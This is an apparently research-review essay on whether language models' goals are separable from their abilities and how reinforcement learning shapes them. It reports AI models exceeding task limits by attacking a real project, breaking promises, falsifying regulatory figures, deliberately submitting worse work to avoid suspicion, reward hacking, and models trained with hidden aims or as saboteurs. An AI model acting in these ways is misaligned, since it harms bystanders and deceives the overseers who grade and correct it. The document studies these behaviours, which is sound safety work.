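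Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss decided which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model had no such preference. Something that post-training had taught the model about the Assistant's preferences was therefore affecting text that was supposed to come from the user. This might be a small sign of goals outside the character, or the model's predictions about the user might simply have changed as a side effect of the training.

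The objection is therefore right that being able to portray aims isn't the same as having them, but this alone is no reason to believe that the model has other aims behind the characters. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect that it usually doesn't. Pretraining has already given the model a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and training can probably produce a helpful assistant more easily by adapting that ability than by building a new agent from nothing. They also note that reinforcement learning can build a goal-directed system from nothing, as it did with programs that learned chess and Go without human games. They expect much longer post-training to give a model more opportunity to develop goals outside its personas, although in their experience the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially.

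## Whether a model's goals can change while its abilities stay

Unlike the farm-planning program, a trained network has no separate goal that a developer could swap out. To change what it pursues, researchers have to train it further or alter its internal activity while it runs, and either method might also damage its abilities. If every attempt to give a capable network a bad aim also made it less capable, that would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that no goal is harder than another to combine with intelligence.

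### One model, several characters

A direct test is to give copies of one model different aims and set them all the same exams. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It described each of 11 characters in about ten first-person statements. Most, such as the sarcastic and poetic characters, differ more in manner than in aims. But the "flourishing" character puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares deeply about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one is a saboteur who hides malice in advice that sounds helpful.

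A larger model answered a set of requests in character, and each small model learned to prefer these answers to its own ordinary ones. It then wrote 12,000 texts in its new character, including biographies of itself and conversations between two copies of itself, and trained on those too.

To see whether this had worked, the researchers looked at the models' choices instead of their self-descriptions. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing which, and had another model judge from the answer which trait it had picked. They used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. The trained characters also tended to persist when a prompt told the model to drop any role-play, whereas characters set only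 by a prompt often disappeared.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, ARC Challenge has school science questions, and WinoGrande has pronoun puzzles like the one about the councilmen.

| Model | Character | MMLU | ARC Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 67.4 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| | Flourishing | 64.1 | 56.0 | 71.5 |
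| | Loving | 65.3 | 58.4 | 71.6 |
| | Misaligned | 53.9 | 41.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 74.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| | Flourishing | 74.2 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| | Loving | 74.4 | 60.5 | 70.0 |
| | Misaligned | 73.5 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 60.6 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| | Flourishing | 59.5 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| | Loving | 59.2 | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| | Misaligned | 56.8 | 49.3 | 61.8 |

The standard error is more than three points on MMLU and about one and a half on the other two tests, so the two kind characters lowered scores little, if at all. The saboteur's results are harder to interpret. Llama's saboteur scored 17 points lower than the original on the science questions and Qwen's scored 6 points lower, but Qwen's saboteur did about as well as the original on MMLU and better on the pronoun puzzles.

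Maiya and colleagues point out that the losses may be by design. The saboteur's description calls for plausible but misleading information, and its training examples included many subtly wrong answers. With four options per question, a model that had forgotten everything would score about 25%, and one that knew every answer and always avoided it would score zero. A score of 41.9% could therefore come from forgetting, sabotage or a mixture. One way to find out would be to retrain the model a little and see how quickly the right answers return.

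The experiment has other limits. Exams and short conversations are weak evidence of how the models would behave on a long task, in which the loving character and the saboteur would have to plan for different outcomes. The models are also small, and the training method changed each of them only slightly. Maiya and colleagues think this slight change may partly explain why the models kept their abilities.

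Researchers have also trained models to have hidden aims. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models for testing detection methods. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, which it doesn't disclose when asked. The behaviours were easier to detect in models that learned them from synthetic documents than in models that learned them from demonstrations. The collection is good evidence that quite specific aims can be added to a language model, but any resulting loss of ability is harder to measure in a model that hides its aims, since it may do badly on some tests on purpose.

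A model's abilities and goals can even change at different times within one training run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad examples mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests for emergent misalignment can score a loss of ability as bad values, so such comparisons need careful scoring.

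### What steering costs

Steering means pushing a network's internal activity in a direction associated with some trait, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona" feature. It leaves the weights unchanged but may still reduce the model's abilities. Maiya and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on "persona vectors" (directions found from plain descriptions of traits), saw scores on general tests fall as the push got stronger.

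Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much performance two Llama models lost when made to show each of 14 traits, including funny, concise, authoritative and misleading. They gave the models 171 MMLU questions and asked for reasoning before each answer. The prompt requested the trait in one condition, a commercial tool called Auto Steer produced it in another, and a third condition combined the two. Another model scored how well each answer showed the trait, on a scale up to 5.

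| Model | Measure | No trait requested | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Trait score | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Trait score | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Steering made the traits more visible and the answers much worse, while prompting did not make the answers worse. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from the steering method, not the traits. The comparison with prompting is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the prompts hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, and such a small change would be unlikely to affect the quality of its answers. Other results in the study support the conclusion better. In the smaller model, combining the two methods produced more of the trait than steering alone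 and harmed the answers less. Steering that model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve, even though explaining a subject clearly doesn't require knowing less about it.

Part of the drop also came from responses that did not finish properly, because the researchers counted a response without a marked answer as wrong. Steered responses were often incoherent.

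*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a model with 70 billion weights towards compassion and towards honesty. With one method, steering towards compassion left the model's abilities largely intact, while steering towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method was supposed to act only when the model's activity fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in this model neutral text also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting words that needed no correction. The lower score therefore doesn't show that honesty conflicts with knowledge.

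A good exam score doesn't guarantee that steering was harmless, either. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that pushing a model of 7 billion weights towards a trait made its writing incoherent while its MMLU score barely moved. Pushing it away from a trait was safer, but a strong enough push still damaged the writing.

Most of the traits in these experiments, such as being funny, are matters of style rather than final goals. Still, the experiments show how a crude change to a network can make values and abilities look more closely tied than they are. Character training produced much more coherent answers than steering. When Maiya and colleagues used a model to compare the two, it chose the trained characters' answers in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on which small model had written them.

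### Morality, grammar and price

Steering for one trait can also affect others because networks don't always store them separately. People can distinguish moral value from grammatical correctness and monetary value, and *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models can too. The study used 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes, and another four that mentioned a background object, such as a watch costing $25, $450 or $7,500. In both sets, the morality of the act had almost no correlation with the grammar or the price.

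People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, but many models mixed the two. When Qwen 2.5 7B rated grammar from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of the act's morality, and only 0.30 with the price of the object. Grammar and price didn't affect the models' moral ratings, which agreed closely with people's.

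Some models did better. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, mixed morality with price in its ratings (0.46) but hardly with grammar (0.09). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the same pattern more weakly.

To find out whether moral information was causing the errors, Cho and colleagues used a technique called directional ablation. They recorded a network's internal activity while it read 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity that goes with moral goodness. If $h$ is the activity at some point and $v$ is the moral direction, scaled to length one, then $h\cdot v$ measures how much moral goodness the activity registers. Ordinary ablation removes that part, and the stronger version that the study used reverses it:

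$$h_{\text{removed}} = h-(h\cdot v)\,v,\qquad h_{\text{reversed}} = h-2\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

If the model's activity measures 3 along the moral direction, where positive values mean good, removing that component changes the value to 0 and reversing it changes the value to −3. Neither edit changes anything at right angles to that direction.

Reversal made Qwen 2.5 7B worse at judging morality, as expected, and the correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. But the model became better at judging grammar, and the correlation between its ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Judgements unrelated to value, such as those about the sizes of animals, didn't change. Two other models gave similar results. The 0.55 comes from the layer where the intervention worked best, so it overstates what a researcher who had to choose a layer in advance would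 get.

Reversal worked more reliably than removal, even though one would expect it to replace a bias in favour of good deeds with a bias against them. Cho and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that moral information may be stored redundantly, which could explain the result. Suppose a kind deed adds 4 points to the rating of a watch, and half of this effect comes through the direction that the researchers found. Removing that half leaves a bias of 2 points, while reversing it subtracts another 2 and leaves no bias.

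The entanglement was already present in base models, so it doesn't come only from later training. Cho and colleagues suspect it begins with ordinary language, which uses the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects. They also suspect the entanglement helps explain emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning that reverses one kind of value could affect others stored close to it.

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to adjust a network's morals without changing anything else, but they don't show that intelligence depends on good values. Interfering with the moral direction made the models more accurate at the other two tasks, and models such as GPT-5.4 nano can separate morality from grammar. The experiments also measured how models rate things, which is a kind of knowledge. A model could rate kidney donation at 9 out of 10 without the rating affecting what it decides to do.

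### Knowing what people want

Many older warnings about AI involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. But a language model can correctly predict that nobody who asks for a cure wants this. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal because they understand morality well.

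Thorstad (2026) takes up this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad expects goal misgeneralisation to become less likely for similar reasons. In one experiment, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. A system that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why that would be a mistake.

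This is part of a larger argument about whether AI systems would try to take power from humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. An AI system that valued many things might likewise want more power but refuse to do terrible harm to get it. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some unintended goals, but asks for a reason to think they would be bad enough to make the system indifferent to such harm.

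The older reply is that a system may know exactly what people want and not care. The *If Anyone Builds It* page illustrates this with a mind that gets top marks in an ethics exam and goes on making titanium cubes. The reply is strongest where goals come from training instead of from a request. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent had no verbal instruction to misread. Even if it had understood perfectly that gardeners wanted the plants watered, the bucket would have earned the same reward.

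So the argument from understanding works best for requests that reach a model as text. Even then, it must also show that a model that interprets a request correctly will act on that interpretation. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o tests only the interpretation, because the model had nothing to do except answer. It had no long task to finish, and the harmful option offered no practical advantage.

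### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

An incident in July 2026 made it possible to compare a model's answers with its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the computer-security skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project unconnected to the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as an invented character in the exercise.

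If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version or asked it about the situation.

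With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that the attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

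The result counts against the assumption that a model will avoid an act if it understands that the act is harmful. Mythos 5 could work out that the act was harmful, but this made no measurable difference to what it did. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition evidently influenced its behavior, and the harm itself perhaps did so much less, so "It knows and doesn't care" doesn't fit all the evidence.

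An indifferent model would also have little reason to make excuses, and Mythos 5 made many. For example, it argued that no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning because that was the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 offered such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

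Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may not use what it knows during a task if nothing prompts it to, even if it would state that knowledge immediately when asked directly.

Models with similar knowledge of harm can behave very differently. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5. When Mythos 5 stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Some of the difference may arise because the better-behaved Anthropic models were more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests of their conduct.

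None of this refutes Thorstad's conclusion about catastrophe, since the model was trying to finish a task people had given it and nothing in the incident suggests it wanted power for itself. But the incident does show that a good answer to a question about tumours or strangers is weak evidence of how a model will act when the harmful option is useful. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish. Their evidence for both explanations is indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

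## How reinforcement learning changes what a model pursues

Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured whatever reasoning let Mythos 5 finish its task. Steven Byrnes makes a more general argument of this kind in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Byrnes predicts that such a system would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its aims, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent it. But Byrnes agrees that today's language models are mostly not ruthless.

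### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's argument begins with what a superintelligent system could do, such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new field of science. Acting at random wouldn't achieve such things, so something must explain how the system finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system learned to do what a skilled person would do in the same situation, or it aims for certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Consequentialist algorithms look for the best way to reach an objective by any available means, which makes them ruthless by default. Since imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out, a superintelligent system would have to rely on consequentialism.

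An impressive achievement needs an explanation, but the search that explains it may have happened outside the system. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played strongly without looking ahead, because Stockfish had already done the searching. Similarly, RL training searches over attempts, and the finished network may keep only the habits that scored well, without wanting any outcome. But Byrnes has in mind achievements like running a company for years, and stored habits are unlikely to be enough for that because new situations keep arising.

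Commenters on the essay have questioned whether there are only two explanations. One points out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome. A network that learns from photographs how shadows fall is also doing neither. But a system that knows what will happen still needs some way to choose its actions.

People plan and learn from rewards but mostly aren't ruthless, so they seem to be a counterexample to the claim about ruthlessness. Byrnes accepts this and credits the social instincts that evolution gave us. AI developers might build in something similar, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how, because a strong search for outcomes distorts even harmless aims. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an aim to maximize the chance that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to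 get caught lying". People therefore show that a system can search for outcomes without being ruthless, but this doesn't assure us that AI training will produce such a system.

The claim that imitation can't go far beyond human data is harder to judge than it was when Byrnes published the essay in February 2026. The models that later disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures had learned from both human text and RL. Neither result tests Byrnes's claim, which is about whole new sciences built on one another without human help, as in the sealed-box thought experiment. But the results make it more important to know what happens when a system starts with human-like dispositions and then learns from outcomes.

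One commenter suggests that developers could first train a model to have a decent character, then keep training that character while the model learns to be a better scientist or entrepreneur. The model might also interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, and notice when a subgoal conflicts with them. The commenter thinks this approach is more than 50% likely to produce "nice AIs", but is less confident about superintelligent ones.

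Byrnes replies that if a system learned for centuries without human input, its standard for choosing which ideas to keep would act as an objective, and that objective would eventually far outweigh whatever the system had learned from people. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can study how quickly and in which direction scores change the dispositions of present models.

### How a test can reward cheating

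Suppose developers train a model on hard bugs, including the crash on 29 February. They score each attempt with a single test, which checks that the program gives the right weekday for 29 February 2028. In 98% of its attempts, the model looks for the faulty line, but only 1% of these attempts pass. In the other 2%, it adds a line that returns "Tuesday" for that one date. This always passes, although the program still crashes on 29 February in all other leap years.

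Out of 10,000 attempts, 98 real repairs and 200 fake ones pass the test. A model that rarely cheats has therefore earned two thirds of its rewards by cheating. If the next version simply copies the successful attempts in proportion, it will cheat 67% of the time, and the version after that 99.5% of the time. More generally, let $p_n$ be the share of attempts that use one strategy after $n$ rounds of such training, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the success rates of that strategy and its alternative. Then

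$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^n$$

In practice, RL usually changes a model less in each round, and the model would also get better at real repairs. If the bug were easy to fix and almost every real repair passed, cheating would have hardly any advantage. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model to do but easy to fake.

The score does not show which aim the model has acquired. It might have learned a narrow trick for dates, a habit of making tests pass by any means, or a general tendency to work out what the grader checks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the problem formally. An agent is shaped by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, whatever the evaluator's reasons. If an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, completing it earns a reward in every situation, including those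 where a human judge would have objected.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, a kind of behaviour such as telling the computer to skip a difficult test, from reward-seeking, a tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can learn a few hacks without becoming a reward-seeker, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right things.

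Training that rewards cheating can also lead to other misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite work published in 2025 by MacDiarmid and others, who found that training a model on open reward hacking made it behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. The effect was reduced when the training instructions said that exploiting the test was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model can then earn its reward without disobeying its instructions. Similarly, training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned when the user has asked for insecure code. In both cases, the request makes the same action consistent with a more innocent character. Inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy, and Højmark and colleagues cite a later study in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

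### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and some other authority preferred. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an imaginary European law.

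One copy of a model might learn from documents that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while a second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy then used double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the difference of 70 percentage points would measure how strongly the model favored the grader's preference over the users'. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

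The researchers used this roundabout method because a model may not believe a prompt that says OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain quotation mark, or may realise that the prompt is a test. If the documents described only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing. This inference spoiled the measurement in early experiments, so the team always described two authorities who disagreed.

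They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. This may be because the original model already tended to favour the grader, and the training on users' preferences had been the least successful.

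The main experiment used four saved versions from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. This run trained only for capability, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each version, the team trained 36 copies on different documents and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against every other authority. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the preference between them changed comparatively little. RL therefore affected how the model treated its grader in particular, not just how strongly it reacted to documents about authorities.

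The team also tested honesty, because the choice of quotation marks is harmless. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

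| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version of the model would break a promise, and multiplied those odds by 68 for the late version. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a report to regulators, this belief again affected the late version much more than the early one.

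The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the lying. This fits a model whose honesty depends on what it expects to be rewarded, which might stop being honest if it believed that nobody was checking. In one selected example, the late version recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, considered what the grader would accept, and broke the promise anyway.

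Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to hack rewards. On one question of coding style, the grader's average advantage over the three rival authorities rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence for the trend in o3 has several weaknesses. The increase was smaller on two of the sets of coding tasks, and the results there were mixed. The models didn't always recall the documents when they needed them, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some detail of the documents favoured one authority. All four versions also came from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find it. RL with verifiable rewards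 therefore doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or its training tasks may have offered fewer rewards for thinking about the grader.

Newer models sometimes reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a version of Claude Mythos submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite its report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the part of Claude Fable 5's activity that represented graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence that thoughts about the grader were affecting the model's behaviour than anything the model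 wrote.

### When general strategies win

A model can earn high reward without reasoning about reward, so it isn't obvious why RL should favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* studies this question with a mathematical toy model. In each attempt, the system either reasons about how to get the reward or uses a skill specific to the task. Whichever works better becomes more common, much as in the formula for cheating, but both can also improve with practice.

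In this model, reward-seeking can win because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. The outcome also depends on how well each kind of learning transfers to other tasks. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, each specific skill gets 100 rounds of practice, and with 1,000 kinds, each gets one. A strategy that works on every task and transfers fully gets 1,000 rounds in both cases. More variety therefore favours the general strategy, even if the model rarely used it at first.

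Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and RL methods. The framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

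The usual advice for avoiding unintended goals is to make training more varied. This kept Shah and colleagues' agent from hoarding shields because hoarding scored badly in some of the added situations. But a competent reward-seeker does whatever scores well in each training situation, so adding situations can't expose it unless it misjudges what the grader will reward.

Reward-seeking is one of several general strategies. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments. So is trying to do what the user wants, which earns nearly the same reward as reward-seeking when the graders are accurate. Suppose 2% of training tasks have a faulty test, and on those tasks a reward-seeker always passes while a model that follows the user's intentions always fails. If both pass 80% of the other tasks, their overall success rates are 80.4% and 78.4%. By the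 formula for cheating, the reward-seeker's odds would grow by 2.6% in each round. Repairing the tests would remove this advantage. Inoculation prompting might too, because it would permit a model that follows instructions to exploit the faulty tests.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training would strongly favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The toy model also has weaknesses, which its author acknowledges. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward. A commenter adds that it leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. If a reward-seeker still needs all the specific skills, thinking about the grader may be extra work with little benefit.

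### How quickly RL wears away what came from people

Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to be "diluted away" as a system continues to learn from outcomes. Measured by computation, this dilution is well under way. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that RL now on balance uses more computation than pretraining. Reflection AI's open model Beam, for example, spent just under four weeks in pretraining on 6,144 graphics processors and then four weeks in RL on about 10,500.

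RL's contribution looks far smaller when measured in information. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens and RL more than 100 million attempts. At Ord's rate of about 3 bits per token and at most 1 bit per pass-or-fail attempt, RL would have provided about one part in 700,000 of the information. Some of the scores may have carried more than one bit, but RL's share would still be very small.

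Neither measure shows how much the model's goals have changed. Most of the information in pretraining concerns facts, such as the population of Lisbon or the plot of an opera, and a model can keep all of it while pursuing a different goal. Changing a goal may take very little information if the model already has a disposition to pursue the new one. If one attempt in 1,000 comes from a disposition to pass the test by any means, singling out that disposition takes only about 10 bits, since $2^{10}=1024$. RL doesn't have to teach the model what cheating is, because the model has already learned that from human text. For the same reason, a few thousand examples of bad advice were enough to bring out a malicious character.

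The word "dilution" is also a little misleading, because dilution weakens everything equally, whereas RL acts mainly on what affects the score. Suppose 99% of a model's attempts respect some limit, such as leaving strangers' computers alone, and half of those attempts succeed. The table applies the formula for cheating to show how long the model would keep respecting the limit.

| Success rate when the model ignores the limit | Rounds until half of all attempts ignore it |
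|---|---|
| 50% | Never |
| 51% | 232 |
| 60% | 25 |

A disposition that doesn't affect the score could therefore survive a lot of RL, while one that often lowers it could disappear quickly. Real training follows this pattern less neatly, because changing one thing in a network often changes others as a side effect.

Some measurements are consistent with this account. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on examples and RL with verifiable rewards as ways to make models better at particular tasks. Fine-tuning changed the models' behavior considerably, especially their safety and how well people could control them. RL also raised accuracy on the tasks, but it changed behavior much less and mostly preserved what earlier training had established. But such studies use little RL compared with the amount used to train leading commercial models.

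*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained a Google model, Gemma 4, on documents that set out a charter of values, and then trained it further in different ways. After fine-tuning on examples, models that had started from different documents behaved very differently. After RL without written reasoning, the model that had learned the charter differed from the control by only 8%, and both usually chose the profitable option over the one that fitted the charter. When the model reasoned in writing during RL, it often considered the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then took the profitable option anyway.

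This contrasts with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through RL. Their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not push the model away from what the documents had taught. The behaviour that RL rewards may therefore matter more than the amount of RL.

The effects of RL also depend on what the model tends to do beforehand. In the formula, a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time against 50% for its rival needs 38 rounds to grow from one attempt in 1,000 to half of all attempts, and 76 rounds if it starts at one in a million. If the model never tries the strategy, RL can't reinforce it at all. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" effects and recommends paying attention to a model's dispositions just before heavy RL begins. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*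 (2026) proposes shaping values much earlier, by adding first-person reflections on them to about 10% of pretraining documents, in the hope that values learned from the start will persist better than values added at the end. Even the last documents in pretraining may matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differ only in those documents and examines how much their habit of refusing harmful requests weakens during later training, including RL.

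*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* suggests there may be a threshold. A small amount of RL might just select among the personas a model already has, for example by making it more careful or concise. Past the threshold, RL would favour whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not it resembles any human character. The essay raises the questions of where this change would happen and how to measure it, which nobody has answered yet.

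### Using RL to train character

RL can also reward good conduct, which is what the optimistic commenter hoped developers would keep doing. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including some in fields the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted under prompts designed to undo it.

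*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. A modest amount of RL can therefore move a model's character in a good direction as well as a bad one. The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve those models, which may also have had less room for improvement.

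These results count against the idea that RL always makes a model ruthless, but they don't fully answer Byrnes's worry that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". A model can earn rewards for truthfulness because it has become more truthful, or because it has learned when graders look for truthfulness. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeker to behave well may only update its beliefs about what earns a reward in those situations. Researchers could find out which has happened by repeating the contrasting-documents experiment on a model that has had this kind of character training. If the model has come to value truthfulness for its own sake, it should keep its promise to the supervisor even when it believes that the grader rewards breaking it.

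## Whether goals change as capability grows

Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable and change its goals in the same training run, so a developer who sees both changes can't tell whether one caused the other. Researchers have looked for a connection by comparing models of different capability.

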